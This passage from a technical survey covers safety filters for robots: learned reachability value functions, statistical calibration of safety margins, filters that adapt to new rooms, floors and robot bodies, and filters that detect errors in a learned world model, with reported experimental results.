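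| Two aircraft, 6 variables | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Drone, 13 variables | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

ConDR's filter intervened about as often as DeepReach's, except on the drone, where it intervened in 1.4% of time steps, compared with 0.6% for DeepReach's. On the three-variable problem, raising DeepReach's threshold could also eliminate collisions in runs from safe states, but its filter then intervened 60 to 80% more often than ConDR's.

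In the six-variable problem, ConDR's network labelled only 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, yet 7.8% of runs from safe states ended in a collision. A low error rate over states therefore doesn't ensure a low failure rate over runs, partly because the fallback steers by the slopes of V, which the error rate doesn't measure. Givens and colleagues also trained a version without the term that penalises needlessly low values. It labelled every state unsafe and so never mistook an unsafe state for a safe one, but on the three-variable problem 34.8% of runs with its filter ended in a collision, compared with 17.8% without any filter. The fallback was always in control, and it steered by the slopes of a function that didn't distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

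### Testing the safe set by simulation

Engineers can test the value function and the fallback together by simulating the fallback from many states that the network labels safe. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use such tests to set the intervention threshold δ. The ideal δ is the highest learned value of any state from which the fallback fails. Every state with a higher learned value is then safe under the fallback, however inaccurate the network is.

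Nobody can check every state, so they estimate δ by sampling. They draw N random states with learned values above the current δ and simulate the fallback from each. If any run fails, they raise δ to the highest learned value among the failures and draw a new batch. They stop when a batch contains no failures. If

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

then, with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the remaining states is unsafe. For ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, each batch needs 75,683 states.

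To show that the method copes with a poor network, Lin and Bansal stopped DeepReach's training after 8,000 rounds instead of the usual 100,000. The task was to steer a simulated car around an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres. The procedure finished after four batches with a δ of about 0.37 metres. A filter with this threshold would keep the car more than one obstacle radius from the obstacle's edge.

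Because a batch must contain no failures at all, one odd state with a high learned value can raise δ for the whole state space. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. If k of N simulated runs fail, the share of unsafe states is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, for any ε that satisfies

sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

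The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if a share ε of the states were unsafe. When this probability is tiny, the true share is almost certainly smaller than ε. Lin and Bansal derive the same formula from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from held-out data, and prove the two approaches equivalent.

In simulations of three vehicles that had to avoid one another, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, which implies with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the states labelled safe are safe. By tolerating some failures, Lin and Bansal enlarged the certified region from 56% to 81% of the state space, while the guaranteed share of safe states within it fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, no part of the learned safe set met a 99.99% standard. After they retrained the network on simulated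 outcomes, with extra weight on overestimates, a region covering 19% of the state space met that standard.

The simulated runs did not include worst-case disturbances, which Lin and Bansal leave to future work. The result is also a share of states drawn from a chosen distribution, so sampling differently could change it. The same restriction applies to *From Global to Local* (2026), which computes a probable lower limit on a learned policy's value for whole neighbourhoods of states.

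### Calibrating a quadruped's value network

*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) calibrates a network for a four-legged robot that walks through unfamiliar places. The network estimates V from a laser scan, the robot's position and heading, and a bound on how far the robot's motion may deviate from the model. The model has only three state variables, so a grid solver can compute V for any arrangement of obstacles. Lin and colleagues computed it for 1,000 training environments and 100 validation environments, each with one to ten round obstacles placed at random. This let them compare the network's output directly with a nearly exact answer.

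They drew ten million samples from the validation environments and calculated

error = V_network − V

for each. A positive error is an overestimate. They then looked for a margin that at most a chosen share of errors exceeds, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹². For a share of 1%, about 100,000 of the samples could exceed the margin if there were no sampling uncertainty. The formula above lowers this to about 97,800, so the extra confidence costs very little with so many samples.

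| Share of states with a larger overestimate | Margin δ |
|---|---|
| at most 10% | 0.22 m |
| at most 1% | 0.49 m |
| at most 0.1% | 0.99 m |

Each tenfold reduction in the violation rate roughly doubles the margin, because a few of the network's errors are much larger than the rest. Lin and colleagues chose 0.49 metres as a compromise between caution and performance. Their filter leaves the robot's commands alone while the network's output exceeds this margin, and otherwise corrects them.

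The strictest margin would be impractical indoors. V is never greater than the distance to the nearest obstacle, so it never exceeds 0.99 metres in a corridor less than about 2 metres wide. If its estimates of V were accurate, a filter with the strictest margin would intervene at every step along the corridor.

### From sampled states to whole trips

The 1% in the table is a share of sampled states, but the robot's owner cares about trips. A one-minute trip with ten checks per second covers 600 states. If each state had an independent 1% chance of an overestimate above 0.49 metres, only about one trip in 400 would have no such overestimate.

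The calibration doesn't determine how many trips will fail. Even if trips visited states in the same proportions as the samples, large overestimates at exactly 1% of states could affect anywhere from 1% to 100% of trips. Errors at neighbouring states are similar, so the overestimates would be concentrated in fewer trips than if the errors were independent. An overestimate also doesn't always lead to a collision. It matters when the robot is near the edge of the safe set and the task policy pushes it over.

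A designer could get a guarantee for a whole trip by adding up the risks of its individual states. To keep the chance of a large overestimate below 1% per trip, the rate per state would have to be below 1% divided by 600, or one state in 60,000. That is 60 times stricter than the lowest rate in the table, which already requires a margin of 0.99 metres.

A better option is to calibrate on whole trips, using the largest error in each trip as its score. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for predictions of a pedestrian's path. With 100 recorded trips and an allowed failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 96th smallest score. The guarantee then covers every moment of a new trip at once. The disadvantage is that each trip counts as one data point, even if it contains thousands of states.

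A similar problem affects the quadruped's ten million samples, which come from only 100 environments, about 100,000 from each. Samples from the same environment share the same obstacles, so they reveal little about the network's accuracy elsewhere. The confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹² covers only the random choice of samples from the validation set, not the choice of the 100 environments. A network that was badly wrong almost everywhere in one environment and accurate in the other 99 could still meet the 1% limit.

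For comparison, suppose that an engineer tested a filter in 100 independent environments and found no fault in any of them. With k = 0, Lin and Bansal's formula reduces to

(1 − ε)¹⁰⁰ ≤ β

At 95% confidence, β is 0.05 and ε is about 3%, so the engineer could conclude only that the filter has a fault in at most about 3% of such environments. At the confidence level used for the quadruped, the limit would be 24%. A limit of 1% at 95% confidence would require 299 environments without a fault, and a limit of 0.1% would require nearly 3,000.

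These limits also apply only to environments like those used for validation. The quadruped's validation environments contained circles with radii between 0.1 and 1 metre, while a home contains table legs, stairs and pets. Hsu and colleagues note that such statistical guarantees assume that deployment conditions come from the same distribution as the test data. They also warn that a statistical assessment can entirely miss severe but unlikely events. They consider sufficiently rare failures acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but not for a self-driving car.

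### How the filter changes its own data

Conformal prediction requires new data to be exchangeable with the calibration data, which means that shuffling the two together would not change their statistical properties. A safety filter can violate this condition when it intervenes, because each intervention changes where the robot goes next.

Suppose engineers calibrate a margin on randomly chosen states, and 1% of states have an overestimate larger than the margin. These states all lie in a narrow band along the edge of the safe set. The band contains 5% of all states, so one in five states within it has such an error. If the task policy keeps driving the robot towards an obstacle, the robot will spend much of its time in this band, because the filter stops it from going further. If it spends half its time there, the overestimate exceeds the margin in 10% of cycles instead of 1%. The rate rises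 even though the network and the building have not changed, because the filter and the task policy together change how often the robot visits each state.

People's reactions to the robot cause a further shift. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian. Engineers record how pedestrians cross in front of a slow car, work out how far they stray from the predicted path, and let the car plan around a zone of that size. If the new plan makes the car accelerate, pedestrians will cross differently, and the old recordings no longer apply. New recordings would change the size of the zone, which would change the plan again.

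Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve this by changing the plan gradually. The car starts with a zone large enough to be safe, for example 2 metres around the pedestrian's predicted path. After each series of drives, the method recalibrates the zone from the new recordings and adds an allowance for how much the next change of plan could alter the pedestrian's movements. This keeps the guarantee valid from one plan to the next, but it requires a known upper limit on how strongly people react to the car. The method produces plans in advance instead of filtering actions as they arise. They test it on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter.

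Other methods correct for the shift statistically. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights calibration data according to how the choice of policy changes the data. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the filter's threshold as the robot runs, but its guarantee holds only on average over time steps, so a trip with a collision could still satisfy it.

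### Simulating the fallback while the robot runs

A filter can simulate each proposed action, followed by the fallback policy, instead of trusting the network's estimate. It accepts the action only if the simulated robot avoids failure until it reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still in a room where nothing moves. If the simulation is accurate, the filter never accepts an unsafe action, so the safety filter theorem applies again.

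The fallback can still be a trained network. Hsu and colleagues describe it as an untrusted oracle, whose suggestions the filter verifies before using them. If the fallback is poor, the filter intervenes earlier, so the robot is less useful but no less safe.

Oh and colleagues compared this kind of filter with one that queries a learned V. They trained a two-wheeled car on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In the goal task, the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the circle task, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a wall. The car's sensor readings were 72 numbers in the goal task and 40 in the circle task, far too many for a grid. Both filters used the same learned fallback. The simulating filter simulated 100 steps ahead and accepted an action if the car slowed almost to a standstill within that time.

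Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The filter based on V allowed some, even with the best of the several thresholds Oh and colleagues tried, but fewer than two common training methods without a filter. Performance in the goal task was nearly identical with the two filters, but in the circle task the car learned faster and scored higher with the simulating filter. Oh and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the filter removing unsafe actions, which left more of the training data for useful driving.

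The test conditions were ideal for this approach because the filter could run the same simulator the car was driving in, so its predictions were exact, and a stationary car was certain to stay safe. On a real robot, the simulation contains errors. If it overestimates the floor's grip, the filter will accept actions that end in a collision, just as a filter based on V would. To allow for bounded errors, the filter can calculate the whole range of states that the disturbances could lead to and require all of them to be safe, but this takes more computing time and leads to more interventions. Hsu and colleagues also describe a variant that needs less computation, which simulates randomly sampled disturbances and gives a probabilistic guarantee.

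The filter also needs a known safe state that the fallback can reach within the simulated time. For a walking humanoid, standing still is safe only if the robot can keep its balance. Nobody has a trustworthy simulator for an arm handling an open bag of sweets. A latent filter could simulate its fallback inside the world model, but the result would be only as reliable as that model.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) reduces the dependence on one fallback. Its filter simulates many random command sequences from the next state and selects the one with the lowest cost, which is negative for safe sequences. The robot can then act freely in situations where a single fixed fallback would have failed, but the filter must run many simulations per cycle.

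### The guarantees side by side

All the guarantees in the table assume that the failure set is complete and that the robot knows its state well enough.

| Approach | What it guarantees | What else must hold | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter theorem | No failure, whatever the task policy does | Dynamics within the disturbance bounds; safe start; monitor never accepts an unsafe action | How to obtain such a monitor for a complex robot |
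| DeepReach convergence | The network approaches V as its largest error approaches zero | V is smooth; training succeeds everywhere | The accuracy of any finished network |
| Solver certificate (CARe) | A limit on one network's error throughout a region | Correct dynamics; the solver finishes | Large problems; times beyond the horizon |
| Training to underestimate (ConDR) | The exact solution of the training problem never exceeds V | Dynamics within the margin ε | The trained network, which only approximates that solution |
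| Sampled simulations of the fallback | At most a set share of states labelled safe is unsafe | Accurate simulator; states drawn as in the test | Worst-case disturbances; failure rate per trip |
| Calibrated margin (quadruped) | At most a set share of states has an overestimate above δ | States and environments like those in the validation set | Failure rate per trip; new kinds of environment |
| Calibration on whole trips | At most a set share of trips exceeds the margin at any moment | New trips resemble the recorded ones, or a known limit on how much they differ | Rare events missing from the recordings |
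| Simulating the fallback in each cycle | No failure, whatever the task policy does | Simulation errors within known bounds; a reachable state known to be safe | Robots without a trustworthy simulator or a safe resting state |

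## Adapting the filter to new places, ground conditions and robots

The value function V depends on where the obstacles are and how the robot moves, and nobody knows either exactly before the robot arrives. One remedy is to train a network on many kinds of rooms and floors and give it the robot's current kind of room and floor as input at run time. Another is to correct V on board as conditions change.

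### A quadruped filter with the room and the floor as inputs

Lin and colleagues, whose calibration margins appear in the previous section, wanted one filter that would protect a four-legged robot in any room and under any walking controller. Their model leaves out the legs. Many such robots have a planner that asks for a forward speed v and a turning rate q, and a separate controller that moves the joints to match. From the planner's side, the robot is a point with a position (x, y) and a heading θ:

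ẋ = v cos θ + w₁

ẏ = v sin θ + w₂

θ̇ = q + w₃

The disturbances w₁, w₂ and w₃ represent every difference between the motion the planner commanded and the motion the legs produced, such as a slip or a slow response. The model is small enough for a grid solver to compute nearly exact values, so the network can learn from them by ordinary supervised learning.

Each of the 1,000 training environments was 10 metres square and had its own random limit on the disturbance, up to 1 m/s in position and 2 rad/s in heading. The solver computed V for the worst disturbance within that limit. Lin and colleagues calculated what a laser scanner would measure in 100 directions from various points. The network learned to reproduce V and its slopes from the scan, the disturbance limit and the robot's state. Generating the data took about 35 minutes and training took 8 hours, both on one graphics card.

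The disturbance limit matters a great deal in this model because the planner can command any speed from 0 to 2 m/s and the modelled robot reaches it instantly. With no disturbance, the robot could stop anywhere, and V would equal the distance to the nearest obstacle. The model has no braking distance, so the disturbance has to account for it.

Suppose the robot faces a long flat wall and may slide towards it at up to 0.5 m/s. Standing still is no longer safe, so it has to turn around and drive away. At 2 radians per second, it slides 0.42 metres before it starts to gain distance. The filter intervenes when V falls to 0.49 metres, the margin that Lin and colleagues chose. With an exact V and no disturbance in heading, it would therefore intervene at these distances:

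| Disturbance limit | Distance lost while turning away | Filter intervenes at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.49 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.42 m | 0.91 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.91 m | 1.40 m |

The robot estimates the limit from its own recent motion. It takes the commands of the last two seconds, works out where they should have brought it without any disturbance, and compares that with its actual position:

w ≈ (actual position − predicted position) / 2 s

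If the robot should have moved 2 metres but moved 2.6, the disturbance was 0.3 m/s. The robot keeps the disturbance estimates from the last two seconds, drops the most extreme fifth, and sets the limit at the mean plus two standard deviations.

The estimated limit lags when a constant disturbance begins suddenly. It reaches only 8% of the true value after half a second, 36% after one second and 96% after two. At 2 m/s, the robot covers a metre in the first half-second. Lin and colleagues name this delay as one cause of the collisions that remained in their tests.

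### Trials against Agile But Safe

The main comparison was with Agile But Safe, whose value network predicts the outcome of one fast policy. In simulation, a Unitree Go1 robot had to cross 100 random courses, each with four round obstacles. Its payload and the floor's friction were near the limits of the walking controllers' training ranges. The speeds below are averages over successful runs.

| Task policy | Filter | Reached the goal | Collided | Speed |
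|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile But Safe's fast policy | None | 75% | 25% | 2.10 m/s |
| Agile But Safe's fast policy | Agile But Safe's own | 80% | 20% | 2.03 m/s |
| Agile But Safe's fast policy | Lin and colleagues' | 91% | 9% | 1.22 m/s |
| Planner that avoids obstacles | None | 72% | 28% | 1.36 m/s |
| Planner that avoids obstacles | Lin and colleagues' | 100% | 0% | 0.97 m/s |
| Planner that ignores obstacles | None | 20% | 80% | 1.70 m/s |
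| Planner that ignores obstacles | Lin and colleagues' | 91% | 8% | 1.04 m/s |

The new filter protected Agile But Safe's policy better than that policy's own filter did, even though it hadn't trained on that policy. But the robot was 40% slower, and the new filter was active 59% of the time, compared with 3% for Agile But Safe's filter. Without the calibration margin, the new filter had a collision rate of 19%, about the same as Agile But Safe's, and the robot was still slower, at 1.70 m/s. Much of the new filter's advantage in simulation therefore came from the extra caution the margin added. Without the disturbance estimate, the new filter was worse than no filter for this policy. The robot collided in 35% of runs and ran out of time in another 25%.

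The trials on the real robot are stronger evidence for adaptation. Lin and colleagues built a course of walls and round obstacles and ran each combination of policy and filter ten times on the normal floor, then ten times with an oil-soaked tarp just before the first obstacle. With Agile But Safe's policy on the normal floor, the robot reached the goal in nine runs using Agile But Safe's own filter and in all ten using the new one. With the tarp, Agile But Safe's filter intervened too late and the robot collided in eight of ten runs. With the new filter, it collided once, ran out of time once and reached the goal in the other eight. Over all five task policies, the robot reached the goal with the new filter in 47 of 50 runs on the normal floor and 40 of 50 with the tarp, compared with 19 and 2 without a filter.

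In narrow corridors, Lin and colleagues had to discard all scanner readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot and remove the calibration margin. Without the margin, the robot had no statistical guarantee in the places where it was closest to obstacles. The researchers believe the cone was necessary because the training environments had scattered obstacles but no walls, so corridor scans were unlike anything the network had trained on.

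### When a new scan changes the safe set

A filter of this kind computes V from the latest scan, so each new scan replaces the whole function. Suppose the braking robot from the earlier examples is travelling at 4 m/s with nothing in view, and a new scan shows a box 3 metres ahead. The robot needs 4 metres to stop, so V drops to −1 metre in a single cycle. A filter that limits how fast V may fall can't prevent this, because the limit applied to the old function, which didn't include the box.

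Derajić states what safety requires here as a cross-update condition: when a new scan arrives, the robot must already be in the safe set that belongs to the new scan. For a robot that can see equally far in every direction, a newly revealed obstacle is still avoidable if

ρ − v_max Δt > β

where ρ is the sensing range, v_max the robot's top speed and Δt the time between scans. β is the greatest distance from an obstacle at which a collision can already be unavoidable. For the braking robot, β is the stopping distance. With a range of 5 metres and ten scans per second, the robot can travel at up to 4.3 m/s on the dry floor but only 3.1 m/s on the slippery one, even if the building turns out to be empty.

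The inequality assumes that new obstacles come into view only at the edge of the sensing range. A box that appears from behind an open door breaks this assumption. Derajić also points out that a robot may be able to avoid each of two obstacles separately but not both together. The inequality is derived for the exact V, so a learned V needs an extra margin or a new check at every update.

Derajić's network doesn't output V directly. It outputs a correction r, which can't be negative, and the filter computes

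V = ℓ − r

The margin ℓ is computed directly from the scan, so V can't be positive inside a detected obstacle, however wrong the network is. But the network can still underestimate r, which is the stopping distance for the braking robot. The filter then treats some states as safe even though the robot can no longer avoid a collision.

Reading a whole map at every query would waste computing time, so Derajić uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork processes the map once per scan and produces a small network that returns r for any robot state until the next scan. A filter only needs V near the robot, which is at the centre of each new map. For a car-like robot, Derajić therefore trained on only the central 16 by 16 positions of a 100-by-100 grid, less than 3% of the total. The maps came from a simulated warehouse. The solver took about 1.2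 hours to compute the correct values for the car-like robot and about 16 hours for a drone model with four state variables instead of three.

### Stopping inside space already seen to be free

The rule that a robot must always be able to stop in space it has already seen to be free avoids this jump because it treats everything unseen as an obstacle.

Suppose the robot has a braking path that ends at rest inside the known free space. It may take the next action if that action leaves it with another such path. Otherwise, it follows the path it already has. As long as nothing in the building moves, new scans can only add to the known free space, so the old path stays clear. The robot can therefore always stop without a collision.

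This works without a map or training, and it covers the box behind the door because unseen space counts as occupied. But it limits the robot's speed. At a blind corner with one metre of visible floor, the braking robot may travel at no more than 2 m/s on the dry floor and 1.4 m/s on the slippery one. Derajić notes that requiring the robot to be able to stop inside observed free space is more restrictive than keeping it in the largest safe set. For example, a robot that could safely swerve around an obstacle must still be able to stop in front of it.

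The rule also needs a reliable lower limit on braking power, so the robot still has to notice an oily floor. The rule fails if someone pushes a chair into space the robot has already marked as free.

### Correcting V while the robot runs

A network that takes the room as an input can respond only to changes that its inputs describe. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, instead recompute V on a grid during operation, starting from the function the robot already has. At each grid point, the update is

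V_new = min{ ℓ, V_old + Δ · max over a of min over w of (∇V_old · ṡ) }

where Δ is a time step, 0.1 seconds in their tests. An ordinary grid solver does the same calculation but starts from ℓ. If a fallen box affects only one corner of a room, most of the old V is still right, and the updates can settle much sooner. The starting function may be a trained network with errors in it. Tonkens and colleagues prove that if the updates settle, every state with V at or above zero is safe, provided the dynamics and disturbance limits are correct.

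The basic algorithm, RefineCBF, provides no guarantees until its updates converge. A more cautious version first allows V only to decrease, until the robot can stay within the remaining safe set, and then allows V to increase again. HJ-Patch, a faster algorithm, updates only the grid points near the edge of the safe set where V may still need to decrease. It can repair a learned V that slightly overestimates safety, but it can't enlarge the safe set when the robot discovers new free space.

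With HJ-Patch and the cautious version, the set of states wrongly labelled safe never grows from one update to the next while conditions stay the same. However, the robot may be in one of those states when conditions change, and Tonkens and colleagues say its safety is then not assured. Each update looks only 0.1 seconds further ahead, and they updated V 2 to 5 times per second on their real robots. Suppose a wall appears 5 metres ahead of the braking robot while it is moving at 4 m/s. With five updates per second, V would stay positive until the wall was about 1.5 metres away, so the robot would brake too late and hit it at more than 3 m/s. If it had braked at once, it would have stopped a metre short.

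The robots in the actual trials faced easier changes. A quadcopter had to fly past a large block with a second obstacle hidden behind it. The quadcopter reached its goal in all 10 flights when RefineCBF responded to the new obstacle, but crashed in all 10 when the filter kept using the original map. In another test, a fan blew across a narrow passage. The adaptive filter got the quadcopter through in 9 of 10 flights, while a filter that assumed still air failed every time.

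These results show that the updates can be fast enough, but the robots relied on external measurements and computing. Tonkens and colleagues simulated the sensors that detected the obstacles and the wind, tracked the robots with external cameras, measured the fan's effect in advance, and ran the computations on a desktop machine. Their models had at most four state variables, and the method needs known equations of motion.

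In simulation, they also tested a filter that computes a separate V for each obstacle and uses the lower value. The robot had to keep moving at 0.1 m/s or more, so it couldn't stop to avoid a collision. The combined function labelled the gap between two obstacles as safe although the robot couldn't avoid both, and the robot collided. Derajić describes the same problem. Solving for V from scratch was too slow and also led to collisions. HJ-Patch kept the robot safe in 9 of 10 runs without a graphics card.

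*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) constructs the Robust Policy control barrier function (CBF) without a grid. It estimates the value function of a chosen policy at run time by simulating that policy under possible disturbances, and uses the estimate as the CBF. The paper treats model errors as disturbances and tests the filter on a real quadcopter. As with any value function for a single policy, a poor policy makes the filter intervene early. The simulated disturbances also have to include the ones that matter for safety.

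### Moving a filter to another robot body

Two robot arms can carry a gripper along the same path with their elbows in different places, so a movement that is safe for one arm may drive the other into an obstacle. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter for several two-armed robots to test whether it would also protect a robot it had not been trained on.

The filter describes a robot as a list of links, each with numbers for its position, orientation, speed and place in the arm. It builds on HoloBrain-0, an existing robot model that encodes camera images, depth and the robot's structure. The network compares each link with each part of the scene, using the distance and direction between them, to produce one safety score per link. The lowest scores largely determine Q. The fallback policy outputs a movement for each joint. Since the same small networks process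 every link, the filter can handle arms with different numbers of joints.

Tabbara and colleagues trained the filter on four robots at a time and tested it on all five, using five simulated tasks such as stacking bowls. They placed a drink carton in the robot's path and used a planner that had no information about the carton as the task policy. The table shows the share of episodes in which the robot, or something it held, touched the carton.

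| Robot | No filter | Filter trained with this robot | Filter trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Average | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

On average, the filter gave some protection to a robot it had not trained on, but it made collisions more frequent with the Piper. The Franka-Panda was the hardest case because it has seven joints per arm and the other robots have six. The filter helped it a little, while three simplified versions of the network made its collision rate worse. Two robots did better when the filter had not trained on them, which suggests that chance differences between training runs explain part of the pattern. HoloBrain-0's earlier training may also have included the held-out robots.

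Even on familiar robots, four episodes in ten ended in a collision, and task success fell from 32% without a filter to 24%. The discount factor of 0.9 may partly explain this. In the earlier example with that setting, doomed states looked unsafe only in the last six cycles before failure, which would be about a quarter of a second at the 25 cycles per second used here. The simulator can pause for each decision, but the filter is also too slow for a real robot at this rate, since a decision takes 73 milliseconds and a cycle lasts 40.

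### People who move

A robot can measure a person's position but can't know where they will go next. The cautious approach is to treat the person's movement as a worst-case disturbance. If the person can walk at 1.5 m/s and the robot can retreat at only 1 m/s, a person trying to reach the robot will catch it from any distance, so V is negative everywhere.

Designers can make the requirement milder by counting contact as a failure only while the robot is moving. The braking robot at 4 m/s needs two seconds to stop, and in that time a person can walk 3 metres towards it, so it would have to start braking 7 metres from anyone in front of it, instead of the 4 metres it needs for a wall. In a busy corridor it would hardly move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and Hsu and colleagues recall that it was common in early research on robots that move among people.

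Predicting what people will do lets the robot move more freely. If a person is crossing the corridor and will probably be gone in a second, the robot can keep driving. But the guarantee then covers only people who behave as predicted, so it doesn't cover someone who stops halfway to look at a phone. Engineers can compromise by allowing for a limited deviation from the prediction. If the person may drift from the predicted path at up to 0.5 m/s, the robot has to allow for 1 metre over its two seconds of braking, instead of 3. Engineers can choose the limit from recordings of pedestrians, but people may react differently once the robot changes how it drives.

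Derajić uses two versions of this idea. One feeds predicted positions of people into the margin function, so ℓ changes over time. The other computes V from the robot's position relative to a single person, with assumed limits on how that person can move, then combines the values for everyone nearby. Because each V accounts for only one person, the combined function can miss cases where the robot can avoid either of two people but not both.

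Lin and colleagues' quadruped doesn't predict how obstacles will move. When someone suddenly put a box in its path, the robot slowed from about 2 m/s and steered around it because the next scan showed the box. But the network treats everything in each scan as stationary, so a person walking towards the robot gets the same V as one standing still in the same place. The disturbance estimate doesn't help, since it measures only the robot's own motion.

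The table shows what each method allows to change and what it assumes. All of the methods keep the failure set that the designer specified.

| Method | What may change | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Network with scan and disturbance limit as inputs | Obstacle layout, grip, payload, walking controller | Surroundings like those in training; obstacles that stand still; time to notice a change in grip |
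| Hypernetwork with the cross-update condition | Obstacle layout | Known dynamics; new obstacles that appear only at the edge of the sensing range |
| Stopping inside known free space | Obstacle layout, including hidden parts | Nothing moves; a known minimum of braking power; a robot that is safe at rest |
| Refining V on a grid | Obstacle layout, wind, motor limits | Few state variables; known equations of motion; enough time for the updates to settle |
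| Robust Policy CBF | Disturbances and model errors | A good policy to simulate; simulated disturbances that include the harmful ones |
| CrossSafe | The robot's body | An accurate description of the body; obstacles and tasks like those in training |
| Worst-case assumption about people | Any movement up to a set speed | Enough space to keep far away from everyone |
| Prediction of people's movement | Where people are and which way they are heading | People who stay close to the prediction |

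## Detecting that the filter's model of the world is wrong

A latent safety filter learns its value function V from futures that its world model predicts. If the model predicts a harmless outcome for a dangerous action, V is too high and the filter lets the action through. Nothing in V reveals the error, so researchers have looked for a second signal of when the world model is unreliable. Three recent filters use disagreement among several predictors, inconsistency within the value function, and the gap between predicted and observed states.

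### How a dangerous action comes to look safe

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a simple example. A simulated car has to stay out of two areas, but the recordings used to train its world model never show it entering one of them. If the car drives into that area, the model predicts that it will suddenly jump to somewhere safe, because the model has learned to produce scenes like those in its recordings.

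Training V amplifies such errors because the maximum over actions favours overestimates. If the model wrongly predicts that one action avoids failure, a doomed state looks safe, even if the model is right about every other action. The fallback policy learns to choose that action, and the error spreads to every earlier state from which the car can reach the doomed one.

In a test with one round obstacle, Seo and colleagues trained a world model on 1,000 careful drives and only 50 random ones. The plain latent filter labelled 30% of the unsafe states as safe. From 181 starting states where the car was heading for the obstacle but could still avoid it, the fallback avoided it in only 63% of cases. Missing data caused most of the errors, since using 500 random drives instead of 50 raised the filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) from 84% to 97%.

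*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a much larger model, trained on video from 200 simulated tasks. The model's errors were concentrated where the recordings were sparse, and took three forms. The encoder could replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one, for example by giving a new maze the walls of an old one. The predictor could ignore the action. Longer predictions could drift into impossible events, such as a Pong ball returning to play after a point. A predictor that ignores the action would be especially harmful in a safety filter, because every action would get the same value and the fallback would have no basis for choosing one.

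### Treating disagreement as a failure

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, adds an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Each network takes the current latent state and an action, and predicts a range of next latent states. Where the recordings are plentiful, the networks end up with similar predictions. Elsewhere the data constrain them little, and their predictions differ. The filter measures this as

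u = H(all predictions combined) − average H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If every network predicts the same wide range because the outcome really is random, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each predicts a narrow range in a different place, u is large. The measure therefore responds to missing knowledge, not to ordinary randomness.

UNISafe then treats high disagreement as a failure, by changing the margin function to

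min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. The margin is negative whenever u exceeds ε, even if the predicted state looks perfectly safe. Because V is trained with this margin, it drops before the robot reaches an unfamiliar situation, and the fallback learns to return to familiar ones.

The filter has to check the step from one state to the next as well as the predicted state. If a car jumps to a safe place, its new state is ordinary, so only the step shows that something is wrong. In a test where the recordings contained no failures, a version that checked only the predicted state had a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 94% for u.

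Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction. For the block task below, they took 100 held-out recordings and, for each one, found the level that u exceeded in 5% of the steps. They set ε to the 96th smallest of these levels. In the test without recorded failures, raising ε by 0.3 cut balanced accuracy from 94% to 71%.

On the car with 50 random drives, UNISafe labelled only 5% of unsafe states as safe, and its fallback avoided the obstacle in 82% of the difficult starts. In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The first task policy in the table learned from rewards, and its runs supplied the filter's training data. The second learned from 200 successful runs.

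| Task policy | Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from rewards | None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Learned from rewards | Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Learned from rewards | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Learned from successful runs | None | 52% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Learned from successful runs | Plain latent filter | 42% | 51% | 7% | 9% |
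| Learned from successful runs | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% | 38% |

With the first policy, which ran from 1,000 random starts, UNISafe halved the failure rate but intervened on more than a third of all steps. With the second, failures were more common with the plain filter than with no filter. UNISafe prevented about two-thirds of the failures but left 28% of the tasks unfinished. It intervened equally often with both policies, so the second policy probably had more trouble resuming its work afterward. Successful runs contain few examples of how to do that.

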